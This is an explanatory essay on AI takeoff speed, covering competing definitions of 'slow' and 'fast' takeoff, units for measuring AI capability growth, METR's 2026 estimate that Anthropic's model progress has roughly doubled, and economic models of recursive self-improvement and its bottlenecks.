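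| Slow, moderate or fast (Bostrom) | How long does it take to go from human level to strong superintelligence? |
| Continuous takeoff (Barnett) | Does progress stay close to its earlier trend? |
| Slow or fast (Christiano) | Does a four-year doubling of output come before a one-year doubling? |
| No takeoff | Does economic growth stay below some very high rate, perhaps 30% a year? |
| Services (Drexler) | Do specialised systems master each task before one system can do them all? |
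| Soft takeoff (Baumann) | How quickly does autonomous AI's share of the economy rise? |
| Event horizon | Is there a point beyond which current models of the future stop working? |
| Accelerating change (the futurist Ray Kurzweil) | Do AI abilities follow smooth exponential curves? |

The catalogue also includes Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff and a distinction between "individual" and "collective" takeoffs. Barnett thinks this distinction is roughly the same as Hanson's question.

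Hanson asked whether growth would be local to one project or spread across the economy. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff is the local case. Hanson thought abilities wouldn't grow so unevenly, because AI would be an input to the whole economy, like electricity, rather than a single invention that arrives at a particular moment. He expected the growth to come from software copies of human brains. Astral Codex Ten describes that part as dated, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying, and describes Christiano as the person who took over the gradualist side of the debate.

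Hanson's question doesn't determine how long a takeoff lasts. One secretive project could pull ahead over five years, or thousands of companies could improve together in five months. But his question may be the one people care about most. A commenter under the LessWrong post on the word "slow" proposed asking whether takeoff is concentrated in one AI, company or country, or distributed across many, because people explaining why speed matters often end up talking about who gains power.

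Another commenter thought Hanson's real point was about how closely people stay connected to AI. If they can learn from AI systems and use them in their own work, they may keep up with progress they would otherwise fall behind. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* similarly proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful alignment work people get done before superintelligence. A takeoff of a few days could then be fully controlled if AI had made the people doing that work productive enough. The amount of alignment work done is closer to what matters for safety than the number of days, but it would be very hard to measure, especially in advance.

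### Is "slow" the wrong word?

The LessWrong post objects to "slow" because a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense might reach superintelligence sooner. In a smooth takeoff, each AI helps to build the next, so progress speeds up throughout. In a discontinuous one, people may not make serious use of AI for AI research until near the end, so they would do most of the work at human speed. The post warns that policymakers may hear "slow takeoff" and assume they have longer to prepare.

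Scott Alexander makes the same argument in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. He draws a gradual curve and a sudden one on the same axes, and the gradual curve is higher at every point. In a footnote, he considers whether this is just because of where he drew the sudden curve's jump. He answers that if a big jump lies ahead, researchers will reach it sooner with AI's help than without it.

Yudkowsky had already criticized Christiano's version of this claim, that AI has a larger impact sooner in a slow takeoff. He said this holds only if both sides agree on when superintelligence becomes reachable. In practice, people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches the top after it. This is a good reply to the claim that slow takeoffs generally come sooner, but it doesn't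 refute Alexander's argument, because he compares two worlds that differ only in whether early AI helps with research.

Some commenters defended the word "slow." One said it describes how steep the curve is, not when it arrives. In that commenter's analogy, someone who drives from Los Angeles to New York on Monday arrives before someone who flies on Friday, but nobody would call driving faster. Another commenter replied that a friend who asks how soon you can be in New York wants an arrival time, and that people usually ask the same question about AI. Someone answered that if you're carrying an ice cream cake to a party and worry about it melting, you want the shortest journey, even if a longer one that starts sooner would get you there earlier.

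The cake is the better comparison for takeoff, because people's chance to respond depends on how long the dangerous part lasts. But the person who suggested it conceded that the word "slow" is confusing in a conversation about timelines.

The word "slow" has also made Christiano's view sound more conventional than it is. Another commenter remembered people who dismissed Yudkowsky's "foom" as science fiction and recommended Christiano's slow takeoff as the sensible alternative. But according to this commenter, Christiano had in mind something like the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would take a year and a half if the original lasted 150 years. Someone else thought Christiano had expected more like five to ten years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even his continuous takeoff is much faster than in any mainstream view.

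Alexander had called this kind of forecast "slow" himself, and he wrote his article on Davidson partly as "penance". He jokes that Davidson's three years would at least give journalists time to publish articles calling the fears overblown.

One commenter in the discussion suggested replacing the labels "slow" and "fast" with three numbers: the years until AI can transform the world, the years from then until it fully reaches human level, and the years from then until it is superhuman. The commenter's own numbers, counting from mid-2024, were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, while a friend's were closer to 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend expected everything to start later, but expected the last step to take about five weeks instead of six months. Calling either forecast slow or fast would lose that difference. Another commenter thought a good description of takeoff should also include how capable AI is at each point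 on the curve.

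## How is capability gained per year measured?

Measuring takeoff speed by capability gained per year requires a unit of capability, and nobody has found a natural one. Researchers instead use effective compute, an index of test scores, the length of tasks an AI can complete, or "years of progress", meaning how many years the same gains would have taken at an earlier pace.

### Units of capability

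Effective compute, the unit in Davidson's model, measures what goes into an AI system. If a developer uses four times as much computing power as last year, and better algorithms get the same result from a third of the computing power, effective compute rises twelvefold. Researchers can estimate computing power from the number of chips and how long they run. But they have to infer algorithms' efficiency from results, such as how much less computing power a new method needs to match an old model. They also can't tell from a twelvefold rise what the new system can do.

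Test scores measure ability more directly, but a single test doesn't last long. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon get nearly everything right, so someone writes a harder test whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many tests. It gives each AI system an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores:

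expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A system whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Since many systems have taken several of the tests, the index can compare two systems that never took the same test. Its scale has no natural zero, so a system at 150 isn't twice as capable as one at 75.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability in human working time. According to Second Thoughts, METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. It rated each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, or that it can do any job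 that takes a person two hours. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many readers had taken METR's rising trend as confirmation that AGI would come within five years, although the study contained little about AGI.

Capability gains are easiest to compare with calendar time when they are measured in years of progress. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, considers a world in which horizons doubled every 3.5 months during 2024 and 2025, compared with an older trend of seven months. Two years at the faster pace would bring nearly seven doublings, or four years of progress at the old pace. Even if the old pace then returned, horizons would stay about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

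### Converting progress into calendar time

The progress multiplier is the current rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated reference period. It converts years of progress into calendar time:

time taken = years of progress ÷ progress multiplier

With a multiplier of 20, progress that would take ten years at the current rate takes half a year. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* raises this concern, noting that some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at today's rate into months.

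The multiplier would probably change during a takeoff, so the calculation has to treat each stage separately and add up the times:

total time = P₁ ÷ m₁ + P₂ ÷ m₂ + P₃ ÷ m₃ + …

Here P is the years of progress in a stage and m is the multiplier during it. Suppose ten years of progress happen in three stages:

| Stage | Years of progress | Multiplier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 12 months |
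| Second | 3 | 5 | About 7 months |
| Third | 5 | 20 | 3 months |
| Whole period | 10 | | About 22 months |

The first stage contains a fifth of the progress but takes more than half of the time. Even if the third stage were instantaneous, the whole period would last about 19 months. Knowing that AI will reach a multiplier of 20 is therefore not enough to work out the length of the takeoff, which also depends on how long AI spends at lower multipliers. The starting point matters too, because the takeoff would last three months if measured from the start of the third stage.

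### Whether progress accelerates depends on the scale

Steady growth on the ECI goes with exponential growth in time horizons. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year while the time horizon grows tenfold:

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Increase in horizon over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | |
| 1 | 165 | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 100 hours | 90 hours |
| 3 | 195 | 1,000 hours | 900 hours |

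Progress is steady on the index but speeds up greatly when measured in hours. Both columns describe the same AI systems, and no experiment could show that one scale is right and the other wrong. So the claim "AI progress is accelerating" is incomplete unless the speaker names a scale.

The date of a milestone doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If the first AI with a 100-hour horizon arrives in March 2028, that date is the same on every scale. This is a good reason to state takeoff speed as the time between milestones, even though milestones are hard to choose and date.

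Years of progress avoid part of the problem, because they depend only on the dates at which the old trend would have reached each level. But someone has to extend the old trend, usually with a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Suppose time horizons rise from one hour to two hours in the reference year and then to eight hours the year after. Someone who extends the trend in doublings expects one doubling a year, so the two doublings in the second year count as two years of progress. Someone who extends it in hours expects one extra hour a year, and counts six years of progress. The multiplier is two or six for the same measurements. (The steamship *Great Eastern*, which was either 400 years or about a decade ahead of its time, is a historical case of this.)

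Company revenue can also be read as showing either steady or accelerating growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd plotted the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart and got what looks like a straight line, which would mean steady exponential growth. But revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three or four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, without either company needing to accelerate.

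### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, attempts to measure the progress multiplier inside an AI company. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, records of spending on running AI agents, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff.

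Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The team disagreed, but METR says most of those who worked on the project came to hold this view. They would not have assumed a clear acceleration, because returns diminish and progress depends on ever more training compute. Some other input would probably have had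 to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as "between October 2023 and October 2025". According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be barely any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the analysis.

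Estimates of capability gained per year depend heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three recent such models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card, or technical report, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes data from unreleased models.

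Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months, or more than four times the usual pace. But a figure from such a short period may reflect a single unusual model. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models, in which case the pace might fall back once computing power returned to its trend. Mowshowitz thinks the later internal models rule out a single jump as the explanation.

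### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR thinks that AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, and guesses about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may do so soon.

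The 80% guess makes it easier to compare METR's result with Anthropic's. Suppose the rate of progress rises from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the rise. Without that extra help the rate would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic's progress can therefore have doubled since 2025 without AI having doubled it. (AI's full effect would be somewhat larger if it was already helping during the earlier period.)

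Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI assistance. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Anthropic had also become less confident in that judgment because its tests were beginning to miss further improvement. Anthropic's claim and METR's later finding could both be correct.

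METR, which had also read a private version, nevertheless concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called exceeding two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. That is less than two, but "roughly two" would have been much more informative. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

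In September, Anthropic still hadn't reported a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz says its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't contradict METR's figure. METR's data also included models that finished training around then or later. One large model can raise the rate for a few months, so a doubling has to last longer than that to count as sustained.

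### Why staff reports give much larger numbers

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

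METR had already questioned such surveys in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Also in May, METR (2026) published its own survey, in which people reported that AI tools made them a median of three times faster but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected such a gap. If AI makes minor charts ten times faster to produce, for example, people may produce many more of them, which adds little value.

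The meaning of a productivity multiplier is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a fourfold gain as meaning that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. A twelvefold gain in this sense would be a much stronger claim, and hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast.

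Code output is easier to count but no easier to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as it had between 2021 and 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that coding agents alone have still more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, doubling what each researcher gets done doesn't necessarily double the company's progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

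### Objections to METR's figure

The AECI covers tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR accepts that the AECI may therefore overstate progress on "messy" work, where nobody can say exactly what a good answer looks like. For example, METR examined code by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software problems. It reported in its *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of that code.

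This shows that benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful AI is. They exaggerate how quickly it improves only if the gap between its performance on graded tasks and on messy ones is growing. That gap might be growing, since AI companies can most easily train models on tasks they can grade. But METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually low, which would inflate the multiplier. If the right figure were 36% higher, the multiplier would fall from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the first case, some of the acceleration is only measurement error. The published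 evidence doesn't settle this, and the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters a lot for judging whether the rate of progress has doubled.

Another possible cause is growth in the computing power that Anthropic uses to run its models. METR's confident statement covers only training. An AI often does better on a test if it can try more approaches and check more of its work, so scores can rise without a better model. *METR Time Horizons* mentions Toby Ord's argument that this kind of spending has driven most of the recent gains, in which case progress would soon return to its pace before 2024. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has replied to Ord. METR saw how much agents spent on the benchmark tasks, so it could look for this effect in a way that outsiders can't.

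Anthropic's tests are also becoming saturated. This probably makes progress look slower, because a model that already gets nearly everything right can't improve its score much. The problem extends beyond Anthropic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) looked at public models two weeks later and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

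The redactions are a more basic difficulty. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit the evidence together.

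Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks". His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions, because he can see the redacted material. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly.

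### What a multiplier of two means for takeoff

METR's result is some evidence for a gradual start to AI takeoff. If Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled while people still direct the research, AI can speed up AI development well before it can do all the work. That fits Christiano's expectation better than the view that AI will contribute little until it suddenly takes over the research. But METR studied only one company, and by most definitions takeoff hasn't begun, because AI hasn't yet reached human level in all areas.

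A constant multiplier of two would not produce a takeoff of months. Ten years of progress would take five years. For a short takeoff, the multiplier has to keep rising. If it starts at two and doubles every *d* years, then *P* years of progress take

time taken = d × log₂(1 + 0.35 × P ÷ d)

Ten years of progress would take about 2.2 years if the multiplier doubled every year, and about 1.5 years if it doubled every six months. To fit that progress into one year, the multiplier would have to double roughly every three months.

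METR found no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but it doesn't show that this will happen. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the current one. Mowshowitz says the report led many people to shorten their forecasts. Those forecasts require a view on whether the multiplier will keep rising, which depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

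They also need to know how much progress a takeoff requires, which METR didn't try to measure. Ten years is only an example. If superintelligence is forty years of progress beyond human-level AI, getting there would take two years even with a multiplier of 20.

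## What determines how long self-improvement takes?

Most models of recursive self-improvement start from a single equation. If A is AI's capability and t is time, then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is how fast capability is rising. The constant k sets the starting speed, and the exponent p sets how much faster progress gets as AI becomes more capable.

Suppose capability doubles. Progress is then 2^p times as fast, but the next doubling has to add twice as much capability as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If p is below 1, the doublings get longer and growth is slower than exponential. If p equals 1, they all take the same time, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, they get shorter. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

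| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | About 37 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | About 20 months |

Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand. If p is 1.5, the tenth doubling takes eight days, and the next ten would take 19 days in total. The equation breaks down after about 20.5 months, when infinitely many doublings would have happened and A would be infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects one to happen. People who use the equation typically think it would stop matching reality before then.

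A thousandfold increase may also be a smaller improvement than it sounds. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, the nonprofit research group where Tom Davidson now works, says in a footnote that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has recently been enough to improve AI by about one step in OpenAI's GPT series. Getting from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took almost three years, so if A measures effective compute, a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) in 20 months would be less than twice as fast. The explosive part would be the next 19 days, when AI would improve by the same amount again.

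Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because each one requires training a new model. The first two doublings still take 6 and 4.2 months, but the next eight take three months each, so the first ten take about 34 months instead of 20. Although the limit looks minor at the start, it eventually matters more than the exponent, since the next ten doublings take 30 months instead of 19 days.

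### Two different numbers called r

Ord calls the exponent *r*. Davidson and his co-authors use *r* for the returns to research, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. The two numbers are easy to confuse because progress speeds up if either is above 1, but they aren't equal.

The link between them comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

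dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is how efficiently AI software uses computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1. If ideas get harder to find, β is above 0. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in A would gradually slow down. But if AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponents then add up to p = 1 + λ − β. Davidson's *r* is λ ÷ β, which gives

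p = 1 + λ × (1 − 1/r)

If *r* is 2 and researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), then p is 1.5 and ten doublings take 20 months, as in the example. If *r* is still 2 but λ is 0.5, then p is 1.25 and ten doublings take 31 months. So you can tell from *r* alone whether progress would speed up, but not how quickly.

### What if training a model takes months?

AI improves in steps, although the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. A system helps to produce a successor, which can't contribute until it exists. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time", and thinks most models have neglected it.

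Suppose the generation time is always three months. AI then goes round the loop four times in a year, and each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't reach infinity no matter how large the rounds are. It can still grow faster than exponentially. If the first generation doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and the fourth by sixteen, it rises 1,024-fold in a year. That is ten doublings in 12 months, even though no generation took less than three. (The 34 months in the earlier example assumed that each generation adds at most one doubling.)

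Capability can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and all of them together take four years. But if the generations took 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total would grow without limit, because the times shrink too slowly.

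The second requirement is that capability keeps growing without a ceiling, which can happen even if each generation adds less than the one before. The two requirements are separate, so an enormous gain in each generation can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly. Ord concludes that growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity is the normal case, whereas the standard equation doesn't allow it.

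Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better methods for the main training run take months. A successor to the lithography machines used to make advanced chips could take decades. He therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Growth would be faster than exponential while AI brought the generation time down towards machine speed. It would then become exponential, though still very fast, and finally level off at some ceiling.

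Training time limits how many generations of models fit into a takeoff of months. If each generation takes three months, an eight-month takeoff has time for only two complete generations. Each would have to be a very large improvement, unless AI shortened the training runs or found ways to improve models between runs.

Ord's result doesn't make such a takeoff impossible, or even especially unlikely. In his example, AI speeds up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, and the world gets a decade of progress every year. He says this would bring many of the same dangers. His result also means the process is harder to monitor. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but nobody could tell from these figures whether it was heading for a singularity.

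### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, considers AI systems that can handle all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. Eth and Davidson asked whether software improvements would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion, because sceptics often point to the limits of hardware.

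In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden modeled how fast and how large an intelligence explosion would be. In their model, how many years of progress fit into one year depends on the speed of research when AI takes over the research, whether the returns to research let progress keep accelerating, and how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their central estimate of the returns as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision.

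That range covers almost every possible outcome. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, the stock of chips stays fixed and researchers never duplicate each other's work, the growth equation gives these times:

| Returns to research (*r*) | Exponent (p) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | About 9,000 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | About 3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | About 15 months |

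At the low end of the range of estimates, self-improvement fizzles out. The central estimate allows a self-sustaining but mild acceleration, judged against the five years that ten doublings would take with no acceleration. At the top of the range, one GPT-sized step would arrive in 15 months and the next within a few days, if no minimum generation time slowed progress.

Estimates from other fields don't narrow this down much. Tadepalli's list includes 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The language model estimate is the most relevant, but it is based on only a few years of data and has a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

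Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions a study, based on interviews with AI researchers, which estimated that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. If that speed-up lasted a year, it would produce two to 20 years of progress. The article contrasts this with more dramatic estimates, such as Davidson's suggestion of a "thousand-fold leap in capabilities over a single year". If he meant effective compute, the two estimates aren't far apart. A thousand-fold increase is roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Taking that step in one year would be about three times as fast as it happened, which is near the bottom of the range from the interviews.

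### Better AI researchers or more of them?

In the model behind Davidson's *r*, research depends only on the total amount of labour, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

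Tadepalli's own model separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose AI can do half of research tasks with unlimited efficiency, but people still have to do the other half. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well one task can stand in for another, total research output could rise only about sixfold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. If no task could stand in for any other, the limits would be twofold and tenfold, respectively.

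Suppose instead that AI learns to do more and more tasks but doesn't become more efficient. The same chips then have to cover all the tasks, so each task gets less computing power. AI can replace people more widely, but the population of AI researchers doesn't grow, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's test suite. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He estimates efficiency growth mainly from the falling cost of getting the same score on a set of graduate-level science questions. He then compares each rate with the growth in research staff, which gives a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1.

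The capability estimate appears to meet its condition comfortably, but its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, and the interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, which is a more reliable finding. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. The estimates he uses for that rate vary from 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

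Even if the conditions hold, takeoff could take years. A return of 1.07 barely meets Tadepalli's definition of an explosion. With that return and a first doubling of six months, the growth equation gives ten doublings in about four years, compared with five years without acceleration. People who hear that an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not may imagine something much faster.

The model also leaves out AI that is better at choosing research directions than any human, except as a gain in efficiency on that task. Such AI could make an explosion faster than calculated. But the model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli regards as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

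### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the slightly different question of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it in so many ways.

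They build up a series of models. In the simplest, better algorithms affect only the search for further algorithms. The next adds a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Later versions include shortages of data and computing power, and a slower loop in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. In the version they use for their estimate, the acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three numbers is above 1:

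returns to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. For example, if the three numbers were 1.2, 0.5 and 1, their product would be 0.6, so each round of improvement would help the next, but not enough to keep progress accelerating. Good overlooked this possibility in his argument for an intelligence explosion.

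Using the Epoch index as the measure of capability, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-improvement can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% a point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach that threshold. If the index rose by 15 points in a year, research would become about 3.6 times as productive at 9% a point, and about eight times as productive at 15%.

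The 9% figure comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. METR's survey found that gains in speed can overstate gains in value, so the true figure may well be lower. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors called their calibration "very loose" and described it as a first draft.

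Tadepalli's return of 1.07 is slightly above the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is clearly below it. The two are compatible because the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli calculates what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over research tasks at recent rates.

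### What could slow the loop down?

AI companies need a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't end up in a public product, and only 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas on. If research always needed ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, extra AI labour would soon add nothing, and progress could be no faster than the growth in computing power. The total stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, which is fast, but a self-sustaining acceleration can't depend on it.

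How long self-improvement takes depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments. An AI with excellent judgement might learn as much from ten small experiments as people learn from a hundred large ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Their data also come from human researchers, who may be a poor guide to what AI could do.

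Data could also run short, depending on the task. AI can generate unlimited practice problems in chess or formal mathematics because a computer can check every answer, but it can't do this for work that nobody knows how to mark. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the economy. AI could get very good at optimising software while improving much more slowly at everything else. Self-improvement would then keep speeding up, but superintelligence, which needs much broader abilities, might still take years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that data won't be a bottleneck, because most improvements in algorithms let AI learn more from the data it already has.

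The models already include diminishing returns, but these may be worse than a smooth equation suggests. Some improvements can be made only once, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Others have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's potential, its efficiency can at most double.

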